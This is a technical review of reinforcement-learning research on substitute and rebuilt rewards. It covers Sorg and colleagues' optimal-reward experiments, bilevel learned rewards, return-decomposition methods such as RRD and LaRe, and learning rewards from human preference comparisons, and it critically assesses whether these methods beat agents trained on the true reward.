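Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. The bracketed term containing c is 0 for an action the agent took one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. With a positive β₂, an agent that cannot find the worm by planning searches the corridors systematically instead of wandering. Setting β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 0 gives the designer's reward.

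For each depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights by running the agent with many pairs and measuring how many worms it ate in 10,000 steps. They then tested the best pair and the designer's reward in 200 trials of 200,000 steps each.

At depth 0 the agent ignores its reward and acts at random, so the substitute made no difference. At depth 8 and above, the agent with the designer's reward behaved optimally, so no substitute could improve on it. At the depths in between, the substitute helped a great deal. At some depths, the agent with the substitute did as well as or better than an agent that planned two steps further with the designer's reward.

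### When the true reward does worse than chance

The second experiment keeps the grid and the recency bonus but gives the agent a different weakness. The agent can now plan arbitrarily far ahead, but it sees the worm only when standing on it. It also treats what it currently sees as the complete state of the world, so its model cannot record which corridors it has already searched.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
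|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | 1.7 |
| Best substitute | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The unbounded agent keeps track of where the worm could still be. The agent with the best substitute reward reached about 65% of the unbounded agent's score, while the agent with the designer's reward ate almost nothing.

Sorg explains that this last agent tends to get stuck exploring the same location. The rules of the task suggest how. Suppose the agent finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor. The next worm always appears in a different corridor, but the agent estimates the chance of a worm from its past counts. It therefore predicts that the top corridor sometimes has a worm and that the others, where it has never found one, have no reward. Each failed check lowers the estimate for the top corridor without bringing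 it to zero, so the agent keeps checking there, even though no worm can appear there until it has eaten one elsewhere. Its average of 1.7 worms in 200,000 steps fits this account. An agent that moves at random doesn't act on false predictions, so it eventually finds the next worm.

The best substitute had a weight of 0.989 on the recency bonus and only 0.147 on eating. The bonus has to be large to outweigh the model's false prediction of food nearby. Checking the same spot repeatedly earns almost no bonus, so the agent moves on.

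The baseline in this experiment received the correct reward at every step, but planning far ahead made its performance worse because its model was faulty. More experience might not have helped either, because the error comes from limits on what the agent can represent. However, the true reward was sparse, with a value of zero except when the agent ate. The experiment therefore shows that a substitute reward can outperform feedback that is accurate at every step, but it doesn't show whether this holds when the feedback is also informative at every step.

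### Faulty models and a swinging arm

In the third experiment, the agent can see the worm, but the middle of the grid contains a dark room of two squares that look identical to the agent. With the designer's reward, the agent keeps entering and leaving the room on the same side because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. The fourth experiment replaces the room with a fan that blows the agent away from the worm. On the fan's square, 95% of moves fail. The agent tries to push through anyway because its model cannot represent the link between the wind and the worm's position.

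For both tasks, the candidate rewards include a term for how badly the model has recently predicted each situation and a bonus for rarely tried actions that fades with experience. The search selected a large penalty for poorly predicted situations, which led the agent to take the longer route.

| Task | Random actions | Designer's reward | Best substitute | Best agent that avoids the trouble spot |
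|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

Sorg and colleagues also tested each substitute reward on the other task. The reward tuned for the fan scored 0.0896 in the dark room, and the one tuned for the dark room scored 0.0782 with the fan. A single set of rounded weights did nearly as well as the tuned weights in both tasks. This is modest evidence of transfer, because the tasks are closely related and the agent was the same, but it shows that the gains did not depend on precise tuning.

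The researchers designed these four tasks to expose a particular weakness. The fifth task is a standard test problem called the acrobot, a two-jointed arm that hangs from a fixed point. The agent must swing the arm's tip above a line by applying force at the middle joint. The designer's reward is −1 per step, and the score is minus the total number of steps the agent needs to complete 50 episodes. The agent uses Q-learning, with a value function that divides each joint angle and speed into k bins.

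The candidate rewards combine a constant with the height h of the tip, which runs from −1 to 1 and must reach 0.5. The best reward was approximately −0.1 + h at every resolution k. It beat the designer's reward at every resolution except k = 2, which was too coarse to use the height. At many resolutions, improving the reward helped more than improving the resolution.

The true reward was a constant −1 per step, which is dense but uninformative. The score also counts steps taken during learning, so it measures how fast the agent learns rather than the quality of its final policy. The substitute reward might harm a stronger agent. It is positive whenever the tip is higher than 0.1, and the agent does not discount, so an agent able to hold the tip just below the line could collect reward forever without finishing.

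### Learning the substitute by gradient

Searching over two or three weights is feasible, but a neural network that computes a reward may have many thousands. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, replaces the search with small adjustments during the agent's lifetime. The agent starts by planning with the designer's reward. After each action, it receives the true reward and adjusts the weights of its own reward so that actions followed by high true reward become more likely. To do this, it has to work out how a small change in the weights would alter its plans, a calculation that closely resembles planning.

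On a version of the worm grid with slightly unreliable movement, adjusting the reward improved the agents at every planning depth below 6. At depth 6, the agents could always plan far enough ahead to reach the worm, and adjusting the reward gave no benefit.

A simpler explanation for part of this gain is that the agents with an adjustable reward adjusted their behaviour directly by trial and error, whereas those with a fixed reward learned only a model of the grid. At depth 0, where the agent does not plan, the learned "reward" is a set of preferences over actions, and the method reduces to an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm trained on the true reward. Learning a reward and planning with it beat this algorithm when the model was correct, but when the model left out the walls between corridors, the depth-0 agent, trained directly on the true reward, learned fastest.

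#### From planning agents to deep reinforcement learning

Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn a policy with a neural network and do not plan. The problem has two levels, so researchers call it bilevel:

- outer level: choose the reward parameters η to maximise J(θ(η)), the policy's return on the true reward r
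- inner level: θ(η) are the policy parameters that result from training on r + λr_η, where r_η is the learned reward and λ its weight

Training a policy to completion for every change to η would be very expensive. Zheng and colleagues instead alternate single updates with step sizes α and β:

θ′ = θ + α · (gradient of the return on r + λr_η)

η′ = η + β · (∂J/∂θ′) · (∂θ′/∂η)

The first update improves the policy on the combined reward. In the second, ∂J/∂θ′ measures how the true return changes with the new policy, and ∂θ′/∂η measures how the new policy would have changed if the learned reward had been slightly different. Their product shows how to change the learned reward so that the next policy update raises the true return more. Both updates use the same episode, with a correction for the change in policy, so the agent needs no extra episodes.

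Zheng and colleagues tested this on 15 Atari games. The baseline agents used the same learning algorithm but trained only on changes in the game score. After 50 million steps, the agents with a learned reward outperformed the baseline in all 15 games, and by more than 10% in nine of them on a scale normalised by human scores. In all but two games, they also beat agents that received a small constant bonus for staying alive.

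The comparison gave the learned reward an advantage, however. For each game, Zheng and colleagues tried six values for its weight and four for a related setting, and plotted the best results, while the baseline kept its default settings. Picking the best of up to 24 noisy results raises the score somewhat even if the learned reward has no effect. Both agents also trained on score changes clipped to between −1 and 1, so the baseline did not train on the exact game score.

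A second set of tests used five simulated robots, with no tuning for individual tasks. Adding the learned reward improved performance on four robots and worsened it on the fifth, a four-legged walker called Ant. But these agents received the true reward only once every 20 steps, as an accumulated sum, so the baseline was weaker than one that received it at every step. A version that trained its policy on the learned reward alone did about as well as the combined reward on three robots, worse on one and better on another. The learned reward evidently contained much of the information in the true one.

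#### Later methods

Gupta and colleagues train the inner agent until its policy settles before they adjust the reward, and calculate how that policy would shift if the reward changed. They use this method to combine the true reward with a designer's hint. Their outer objective also penalises a high discount factor, so it favours rewards that give prompt feedback.

In a pole-balancing task with a misleading hint, Gupta and colleagues' method scored 475.5, while adding the hint directly to the true reward scored 9. With a helpful hint, direct addition did slightly better, at 498.9 against 487.2. These results show that the method can protect against bad hints. Gupta and colleagues compared it with other ways of adding the hint, so the results don't show whether the learned reward beats the true reward alone.

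More recent work mostly covers a wider range of agents and limits. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) simplifies the outer update so that it needs only sample runs from the agent, not the gradient of its policy, and the method therefore works with any reinforcement learning agent. In *Differentiable Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) use a two-level method to build rewards for reasoning agents from structured parts, which they present as an alternative to evolutionary searches that treat the reward as a black box. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Humanoid Robot Locomotion Control* learns a reward for a walking robot but keeps it close to a hand-written one, to preserve the reliability of engineers' existing knowledge.

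*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the range of environments the agent trains in. The outer level picks the reward whose trained policy scores best in separate validation environments. An agent that optimises the true reward perfectly in training may still do badly in other environments, so a substitute reward could help. But the validation scores also give the method information that a baseline trained only on the true reward in the original environments doesn't get.

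### The cost of finding the reward

The designer's reward is already available, but someone has to find the substitute. In the original worm experiments, Sorg and colleagues judged each candidate by its true score over 10,000 steps, experience that the baseline did not receive. At that rate, testing 100 candidates once each would take a million steps, five times the length of a final trial.

Extra experience would probably have done little for the agent stuck in one corridor or the planner that could not look far enough ahead, since neither lacked data. But their designers could have put the same effort into better memory or deeper planning. In the acrobot and Atari tests, the agents were still learning, so extra experience could have improved the baseline directly.

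Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) took up this objection in *Strong Mitigation*. They call it weak mitigation if a better reward exists, however much computation it takes to find, and strong mitigation if the agent still comes out ahead after accounting for the computation used in the search. To test for strong mitigation, they split an agent into two parts that share one computing budget. One part picks a reward and learns from the true score, and the other plans with that reward. The comparison agent spends its whole budget on planning with the true reward.

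One experiment compared learning a reward with planning more deeply on the true reward, using a 5 × 3 worm grid, 20,000 steps and planning depths from 3 to 11. If the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, learning a reward was the better use of the time. With more time, deeper planning on the true reward did better, and at depth 11 it was optimal. Other tasks showed the same pattern with different thresholds. On a larger grid, with a correct model and a more efficient planner, the threshold was about 8 milliseconds.

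The results also depended on how the agent learned its reward. In a simulated taxi task, choosing a different reward for different situations worked well if the planner had a correct model, but failed if the planner had to learn the model at the same time, possibly because the planner's changing behaviour interfered with the choice of rewards. A method that looked for one reward for the whole task did poorly in both cases.

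For a larger test, Bratman and colleagues used Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions on a standard board. Learning a reward nearly doubled the time per move at the largest settings, but at equal time per move, the agent with a learned reward still played better against a fixed opponent.

The comparison is not fully fair, even with equal computing time. The reward-learning agent used the 30,000 games in each trial to learn which squares are worth holding, while the conventional planner could not learn from them. A stronger baseline would have used those games to learn how to evaluate positions. Sorg's thesis partly addresses this by comparing learned rewards with functions that score the positions at the end of a planner's look-ahead. He reports that the learned rewards did better with several kinds of planner, including in Othello.

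The computation needed for the search matters less if the designer can reuse the resulting reward. Bratman and colleagues note that even weak mitigation can be worthwhile if the agent uses the reward for long enough, and the swap between the dark room and the fan suggests that some rewards transfer to related tasks. For a single task, the search can take a great deal of computation. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) defines the outer objective at the optimal solution of the inner one, so evaluating a single reward exactly requires fully training an agent.

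### What happens as the limits loosen

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent gains nothing from a substitute reward, and that substitutes have less opportunity to help as the available agents improve. They state the first part as a claim that E and F perform equally, but their argument is about C and F, the two unlimited agents, and Sorg restates the claim in terms of C and F in a later thesis. The first part is almost true by definition, since C is already optimal for the true reward.

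The prediction that gains shrink on the way to that limit is unproven, and the experiments support it only for agents that are already fairly capable. On the worm grid, the gain was zero for an agent that did not plan, rose at intermediate planning depths and disappeared at depth 8. The acrobot agent also gained nothing at the coarsest resolution. An agent must be capable enough to use a better reward, so improving a very weak agent can increase the gain before further improvements reduce it.

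How limited an agent is also depends on the task. A planning depth of eight does not constrain an agent on a 3 × 3 grid but severely constrains one in Othello. Designers tend to give larger and better-trained agents harder tasks, so the conjecture does not imply that such agents will gain less from substitute rewards in general.

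## Simulated control tasks with per-step rewards rebuilt from episode totals

Sorg and colleagues gave their agents known weaknesses and searched for a reward that suited each agent. Research on return decomposition uses ordinary deep reinforcement learning agents and builds the substitute reward from episode totals. Its usual aim is to recover lost per-step feedback, but Qu and colleagues report cases where agents trained with one such method, LaRe, outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

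### Hiding the rewards and rebuilding them

Most of these experiments use MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a standard set of robot tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional robot with two legs has to run as fast as possible. In HumanoidStandup, a humanoid has to get up from the ground and stay up. The simulator computes a reward at every step, and in the running tasks this reward depends mainly on forward motion.

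To create an episodic version of a task, researchers hide the per-step rewards. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, use the common set-up. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the agent receives only the total, at the last step. Return decomposition then repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode with its current policy, and the software stores the states, the actions and the total.
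2. A credit model, usually a small neural network, assigns a number to each state and action in the stored episodes.
3. Training adjusts the model so that its numbers for each episode add up more closely to that episode's total.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using the model's numbers as rewards.

The third step minimises the same squared error as in the delivery robot example, averaged over all stored episodes. With ψ for the credit model's adjustable weights, the loss is

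L(ψ) = average over stored episodes of (R − Σ f_ψ(sₜ, aₜ))²,

where the sum runs over all steps t of the episode. The model can separate the steps only because similar situations recur in many episodes, in different combinations.

Suppose the delivery robot's runs differ only in route, with a total of 5 for the ramp route and 6 for the flat route. Credits fit both totals exactly if those on the ramp run add up to 5 and the flat route's credit is 1 higher than the ramp's. The totals don't determine how to divide the rest among collecting the parcel, riding the lift and handing the parcel over, because the robot did all three on every run. This doesn't affect the choice of route, since every exact fit favours the flat route by 1. If the robot dropped the parcel on some runs, the totals would also show how much the handover is worth.

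As the data become more varied, the credits should approach the hidden true rewards, provided that the episode total is the sum of those rewards. If return decomposition works perfectly, the agent trains on the true rewards and should do exactly as well as the dense-truth baseline. The strong claim can therefore hold only if the rebuilt rewards differ from the true ones in some way that helps the agent learn.

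### How the methods assign credit

The simplest method, IRCR (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2020), spreads each episode's total uniformly over its steps, without a credit model. The credit for a state and action is therefore the average total of the stored episodes that contain them. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina and colleagues) uses a recurrent neural network to predict the final total after each step of an episode. The credit for a step is the change in that prediction.

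The table shows the credits both methods would give the delivery robot if it took each route equally often. The uniform credits are divided by the episode's four steps to match the scale of the true rewards. RUDDER's credits are the optimal ones from the earlier example, which require perfect predictions.

| Run | Credits | Collect | Ramp or flat route | Lift | Hand over | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
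| Ramp | True rewards | 2 | −1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Ramp | Uniform | 1.375 | 1.25 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 5.375 |
| Ramp | RUDDER | 5.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Flat | True rewards | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Flat | Uniform | 1.375 | 1.5 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 5.625 |
| Flat | RUDDER | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Uniform credits rank the routes correctly but shrink the difference between them from 1 to 0.25, and they no longer add up to the totals. RUDDER's credits keep the full difference. In practice, the total of a long episode is hard to predict, and Ren and colleagues add that RUDDER needs fresh episodes from the current policy. This is a disadvantage because the most data-efficient algorithms reuse old experience.

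#### Fitting the total from a sample of steps

Computing the squared error for one episode requires running the credit model on every step. Ren and colleagues avoid this with randomized return decomposition (RRD). RRD samples K of the episode's T steps, adds up their credits and multiplies the result by T/K to estimate the sum for the whole episode. Their default is K = 64 for episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

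The estimate is right on average, but it varies with the steps sampled, and the squared error punishes this variation. Ren and colleagues prove that the new loss equals the old one plus the average over episodes of

T² · V · (1/K) · (1 − (K − 1)/(T − 1)),

where V is the variance of the credits within the episode. If K equals T, the extra term is zero and RRD becomes ordinary return decomposition. If K is 1, the best solution is the uniform one, provided that all episodes have the same length.

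For the robot's ramp run with K = 2, sampling the first and last of the true rewards gives an estimate of 2 × (2 + 4) = 12, and sampling the middle two gives −2. Over all six possible pairs, the estimates average 5, which is the run's total, and the penalty is 19.7. The smoother credits 1, 1, 1 and 2 also add up to 5, but their penalty is 1, so RRD's loss is lower for them than for the true rewards.

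Ren and colleagues also tested a version of RRD that subtracts the penalty. Over 30 runs per method, the version that keeps the penalty learned faster and reached better policies in most of the MuJoCo tasks. This is some evidence that smooth rewards are easier to learn from. It doesn't show that they are better than the true rewards, because neither version trained on the true rewards. The version without the penalty trained on an imperfect estimate of them, and the penalty may have reduced the errors in that estimate.

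RRD also generally outperformed RUDDER, IRCR and Zheng and colleagues' learned-reward method, which cannot reuse old experience efficiently. On four Atari games, where a single episode can exceed 20,000 steps, RRD beat the other methods in three and lost to IRCR in the fourth.

#### Cutting the episode in two

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced Diaster in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*. The method cuts each episode at a random point. A recurrent network gives one number to the part before the cut and one to the part after it, and is trained to make the two add up to the episode's total reward. The credit for a step is the network's number for the episode through that step minus its number for the episode through the previous step. This credit depends on everything that came earlier, so a second network learns its average for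 each state and action, and the agent trains on that average. Without the second network, performance fell in all four tasks that Lin and colleagues tested.

Ordinary return decomposition is the special case of Diaster with a cut after every step. With no cuts, the network only predicts the episode's total reward. Neither extreme worked well, and one or five cuts gave the best results. Across seven MuJoCo tasks with five runs each, Diaster learned faster than RRD and IRCR in most tasks, but slightly slower in HumanoidStandup.

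### Few comparisons with the true rewards

*Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) drops the earlier methods' assumption that the total is a plain sum of per-step rewards. In its experiments, the delayed reward could depend mostly on the best few steps, so its model, CoDeTr, learns both a reward and an importance weight for each step. When the delayed reward was a plain sum, the weights stayed close to 1, and the agent did about as well as agents trained with earlier methods.

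Xiao and Jiao (2025), in *Likelihood Reward Redistribution*, treat each credit as uncertain. Their model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every step. To train the model on one step, they draw random credits for all the other steps and subtract them from the total. The remainder, r̃, is the target for the step, and the loss is

log σ + (r̃ − μ)² / 2σ².

A larger σ gives an error less weight but increases the first term of the loss, so the loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. With σ fixed at 1 and no random noise, the method reduces to ordinary return decomposition. The full method beat RRD on most of six tasks.

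Xiao and Jiao also measured the correlation between true rewards at consecutive steps. It was 0.97 in HumanoidStandup, 0.88 in the walking task Walker2d and 0.54 in HalfCheetah, but only 0.01 in Reacher, where a robot arm moves towards a target. Smooth credits probably lose little information in tasks such as HumanoidStandup, because the true reward is smooth too.

All these methods aim to match true rewards that the simulator has already computed, yet a direct comparison with those rewards is rare:

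| Method | Main comparisons | Dense-truth agent |
|---|---|---|
| RRD (Ren and colleagues) | RUDDER, IRCR and two methods that learn an extra reward | No |
| Diaster (Lin and colleagues) | RUDDER, IRCR, RRD | No |
| CoDeTr (Tang and colleagues) | An agent trained on the delayed reward, and five methods for delayed rewards | No |
| Likelihood redistribution (Xiao and Jiao) | RRD | No |
| LaRe (Qu and colleagues) | Ordinary return decomposition, IRCR, RRD, Diaster and, for teams, two further methods | Yes |

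The omission makes sense if the aim is to find the best method for tasks without per-step rewards, but it leaves the strong claim untested for the first four methods.

### A language model chooses what to measure

LaRe, short for latent reward, adds a step before the credit model. This step turns the raw state and action into a few numbers that measure different aspects of the task, such as the height of the robot's torso, and the credit model receives those numbers instead. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o writes the code that computes them.

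The fixed part of the prompt asks GPT-4o to identify good and bad behaviours and then write a Python function that returns evaluation factors. The rest describes the task's goal and what the numbers in the state mean. GPT-4o writes five versions of the function and combines them into one. The software runs the result on random states and actions and sends any error message back to GPT-4o until the code works. This check raised the share of functions that ran to 100% on all four tasks that Qu and colleagues examined, from zero on one navigation task and at most 40% on the other three.

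If φ is the finished function, the loss for the credit model is

L(ψ) = average over stored episodes of (R − Σ f_ψ(φ(sₜ, aₜ)))².

GPT-4o has no further role in training, so φ stays fixed while the credit model and the policy improve together. The agent still chooses its actions from the full state, and the factors affect only its reward.

In HumanoidStandup, the state consists of 376 numbers and the action of 17. The published example of GPT-4o's code reduces them to six factors:

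- the height of the torso
- how upright the torso is
- how slowly the torso moves and turns
- how close the joints are to a neutral position
- how slowly the joints move
- how little torque the robot applies

Some of these measures are crude. For example, the simulator describes the torso's orientation with four numbers whose squares add up to 1, and the code subtracts the sum of their absolute values from 1. The result is highest when the torso is upright, but equally high when it is exactly upside down. The credit model can compensate for such flaws because it learns from the totals how much each factor matters and in which direction. When Qu and colleagues had the language model write the whole reward function, without fitting it to the totals, the agents did worse than those trained with LaRe.

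#### Why fewer inputs help

Qu and colleagues use the example of a hidden button that opens a door to illustrate the problem LaRe is meant to solve. A nearby light switch is easier to reach, but the light has no effect on the reward. Early in training, the light happens to be on in many of the successful episodes. A credit model that sees the whole state may therefore give credit for switching on the light, and the agent may get stuck doing so. If the factors leave out the light, the model can't make this mistake.

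The factors in the experiments were much more closely related to the true reward than the raw state was. Qu and colleagues calculated the correlation of each input with the true reward and averaged the results:

| Task | State: inputs | State: correlation | Factors: inputs | Factors: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.22 | 4.8 | 0.53 |
| HumanoidStandup | 376 | 0.20 | 5.6 | 0.49 |
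| Navigation, 6 agents | 26 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 0.50 |
| Predator and prey, 6 agents | 28 | 0.01 | 5.4 | 0.12 |

The factor counts are averages over several generated functions. The factors GPT-4o chose for the predator task had a correlation of only 0.12 with the true reward, so they were much less informative there.

Qu and colleagues also measured the average absolute difference between the credits and the hidden true rewards:

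| Task | LaRe | Ordinary return decomposition | RRD without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.7 | 9.6 | 10.7 |

An agent that scores 10,000 over 1,000 steps of HalfCheetah averages 10 per step. The two older methods have errors about as large as that average, while LaRe's error is 7% of it. The factors clearly helped the credit model recover the true rewards.

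However, a smaller error does not always mean a more useful reward. For the robot's ramp run, RUDDER's ideal credits of 5.5, −0.5, 0 and 0 differ from the true rewards by an average of 2. The credits 1, 1, 1 and 2 differ by only 1.5, but they wrongly reward the ramp. The error measures how closely a proxy resembles the true reward, and a proxy must differ from the true reward to outperform it.

### LaRe against the dense-truth baseline

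Qu and colleagues tested LaRe on four MuJoCo tasks: Reacher, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup. They also used six tasks in which a team of 6, 15 or 30 particles moves on a flat surface. In three of these, the particles have to cover landmarks without colliding, and in the other three they chase faster prey. The single robots learned with the TD3 algorithm and the teams with IPPO. The dense-truth baseline used the same algorithm as LaRe on each task, but with the true reward at every step. Each method had five runs per task, which is too few to establish a small difference.

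LaRe beat all the other decomposition methods across these tasks. Qu and colleagues also compare it with baselines trained on the true per-step rewards and write that its performance is "comparable to or even exceeds theirs", but they claim a win only on "certain tasks". They present the scores as learning curves, without a table of final scores or a count of wins. HumanoidStandup is the only task where they discuss a win in any detail, crediting LaRe with "superior performance compared to baselines with dense rewards".

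Qu and colleagues stopped the runs after 400,000 steps for Reacher, 800,000 for the other MuJoCo tasks and 2 million for the particle tasks. A lead for LaRe at that point could reflect faster learning alone.

Qu and colleagues also combined LaRe with TD3, SAC, DDPG and PPO, and found results comparable to those of the same algorithms trained on dense true rewards. This makes it less likely that LaRe works only because of a quirk of TD3. But since the results were comparable rather than better, they support the claim that LaRe recovers the lost feedback more than the claim that it improves on the true reward.

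#### A task that GPT-4o had never seen

The MuJoCo tasks are popular, and their reward functions are public. GPT-4o's training data may include these functions, in which case its factors could partly reproduce a memorized version of the true reward. To test this, Qu and colleagues invented a task called Triangle Area, in which three agents must maximize the area of the triangle they form without hitting any of three obstacles.

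On the one task designed to rule out memory, LaRe again beat the other decomposition methods, so its advantage over them does not depend on the task being familiar. But it only matched the baseline trained on the true per-step reward, and did not outperform it.

#### Dense rewards stay ahead in StarCraft

An agent trained on the dense true reward clearly outperformed every decomposition method, including LaRe, on one of three maps of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. The team on this map, 1c3s5z, contains several types of unit.

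Qu and colleagues suggest that the gap arose because the learning algorithm, QMIX, uses one reward for the whole team, so LaRe could not credit each unit for its own contribution. But the dense-truth agent also used QMIX with a single team reward, so it had the same limitation. The lack of individual credit therefore can't explain the gap unless it does more harm when the reward is a learned estimate. A simpler explanation is that the credit model recovered the dense reward less accurately on this map.

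StarCraft is also an imperfect test of the question. Agents are scored on the share of battles they win, but the game's usual dense reward counts damage to enemy units as well as victories, so it is itself a proxy for that score.

### The stability explanation

Qu and colleagues attribute the wins to the true reward leaving out implicit factors, such as costs and efficiency, which affect how stable the agent's behaviour is. In HumanoidStandup, the true reward covers the robot's height and its use of force. GPT-4o's factors also include torso posture and joint speed, which Qu and colleagues consider a better match for standing up and keeping balance.

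These experiments score agents by true return, not by the judgement of people watching, who might prefer a steady robot to a wobbly one with the same reward. Steadiness therefore raises the score only if it helps the robot stay high or use less force. An agent that fully optimised the true return would already be as steady as that score requires, so the stability factors can help only by changing how the agent learns.

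The fitting procedure limits their influence further, because the credit model is trained only to match the total of the hidden true rewards. It therefore credits steadiness only as far as steadiness helps predict that total. If the data were unlimited and varied, and the factors fully determined the true reward, the model would recover the true reward and give steadiness no extra credit.

Suppose that robots with a steady torso early in an episode usually manage to stand up later. Their episodes have higher totals, so with limited data the model may still assign part of the total to the steady torso, although the true reward depends only on the height that follows. The agent would then be rewarded before it had managed to stand, which is also the effect of a good potential function.

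Discounting could make such early credit more valuable. Qu and colleagues kept the settings of TD3's official code, which uses a discount factor of 0.99 per step, but scored the agents on the undiscounted return. In training, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value, and one 300 steps away for 5%. Moving some of the later reward forward would reduce the error caused by this mismatch, as in the delivery robot's choice between the parcel and the errand. A higher discount factor for the dense-truth agent might also reduce it.

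A third possibility is that the learned reward is smoother. A model with six inputs can't reproduce every fluctuation in a reward that depends on the full state, and the agent's value estimates may be easier to learn without those fluctuations. RRD's variance penalty offers some support for this idea. The explanation would apply to any suitable set of factors, whether or not they measured stability.

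The small prediction errors are evidence against the first two explanations, at least where Qu and colleagues measured them. Moving credit to earlier steps would make the learned rewards differ from the true ones. In Reacher, the plotted scores range from −20 to −5. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, even a score of −5 averages −0.005 per step, so LaRe's error of 0.0002 is about 4% of the reward. The agent is trained on almost the true reward, so any benefit from redistribution is probably small. The paper gives no such error for HumanoidStandup, where the stability explanation matters most.

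The experiments don't isolate the stability factors either. Qu and colleagues removed the credit model, removed the step that combines the five versions of the code, and replaced GPT-4o's factors with a compressed state learned by a neural network. Each change reduced performance. To test the explanation, they would have to remove only the posture and speed factors and see whether the lead over the baseline trained on the true per-step reward disappeared.

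### What the two propositions prove

Qu and colleagues also give two mathematical results in support of LaRe. Both are based on the number of different inputs the credit model must distinguish. This number is S × A for raw inputs, with S states and A actions, and D for factors, where D is the number of different combinations of factor values.

The first proposition bounds the error in the estimated rewards. The bound grows with the square root of D. The second bounds the regret, the total gap between the best policy's score and the agent's score over K episodes. Leaving out constants, the bound is

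T · D · √K · log(KT/δ),

where T is the length of an episode and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With raw inputs, S × A replaces D. If the factors reduce 1,000 combinations of states and actions to 50, the regret bound falls by a factor of 20 and the error bound by a factor of about 4.5.

Both results assume that the factors determine the true reward exactly, so that r = f*(φ(s, a)) for some function f*. This assumption fails if GPT-4o omits a factor that affects the reward. For example, a credit model given only the robot's height can't reproduce a penalty for using force, however many episodes it is trained on. The proofs also cover a finite number of inputs and an algorithm that deliberately chooses policies with optimistic reward estimates, whereas the MuJoCo experiments use continuous inputs and TD3.

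Even where the assumptions hold, the propositions don't explain a win over the true reward. They compare two agents that learn from episode totals, one with factors and one with raw inputs. The dense-truth agent doesn't have to estimate the reward, so the error bounded in the first proposition is zero from the start. LaRe's error can at best fall to zero as well, and the two agents would then learn from the same reward. The theory supports LaRe's advantage over other decomposition methods and suggests that LaRe should approach the dense-truth baseline, as it did in Triangle Area.

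### The missing control

LaRe's agent differs from the dense-truth agent in two ways: it trains on rewards rebuilt from episode totals, and it benefits from task information from GPT-4o. In HumanoidStandup, for example, the GPT-4o prompt includes the goals of standing up, staying standing and avoiding excessive torque. A win for LaRe could come entirely from this extra information rather than from splitting up a total.

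Giving the same factors to an agent trained on the true per-step rewards would test whether LaRe's win comes from the factors or from hiding those rewards. One version would feed the factors to the agent's policy and value networks as additional inputs. Another would combine the factors into a potential function and add the resulting shaping reward to the true reward. If either agent matched LaRe, the factors would be enough to explain the win, and hiding the per-step rewards would have contributed nothing.

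A third version would keep LaRe's credit model but fit it to the true reward at each step instead of the total, with the loss

average over stored steps of (rₜ − f_ψ(φ(sₜ, aₜ)))².

The agent would then train on the model's output, as in LaRe. If it beat the ordinary agent trained on the true per-step rewards by as much as LaRe does, the benefit would come from passing the reward through a few factors, probably because the result is smoother. If LaRe still did better than all three versions, the most likely explanation would be how it redistributes the episode's total reward over time.

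None of these tests requires new tasks or hidden information. The simulators already compute the true rewards, and Qu and colleagues have published their code.

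## Dense rewards from human comparisons, written code and demonstrations

LaRe and the other decomposition methods start from the true total reward of each episode. Researchers have also built dense rewards from people's choices between short video clips, from code that a language model writes, and from recordings of experts. In simulators, where the true reward is available for comparison, some agents trained on such rewards matched or outperformed agents trained on the true one. But in other controlled tests, a plain reward for reaching the goal produced policies as good as or better than those from a hand-written dense reward.

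### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents that never received the true reward. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called a tie or skipped the pair. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices while a standard algorithm trained the agent on the network's current rewards. New clips came from the agent as it improved.

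The network outputs a reward for each step. If A and B are the sums of these rewards over the two clips, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. If A is 3 and B is 2, the network predicts that the person will choose the first clip with probability 0.73. The loss is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the person's choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if the person chooses the second.

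Each choice is a single judgement about a whole clip, which lasts 15 to 60 steps in the robot tasks, and the network splits it into a reward for every step, so the method is a form of decomposed feedback. Unlike return decomposition, it fits the ranking of two clips instead of the total reward of an episode. Christiano and colleagues also tried fitting the true total reward of each clip with a squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied widely, which makes totals hard to predict. Neither approach was consistently better on Atari games.

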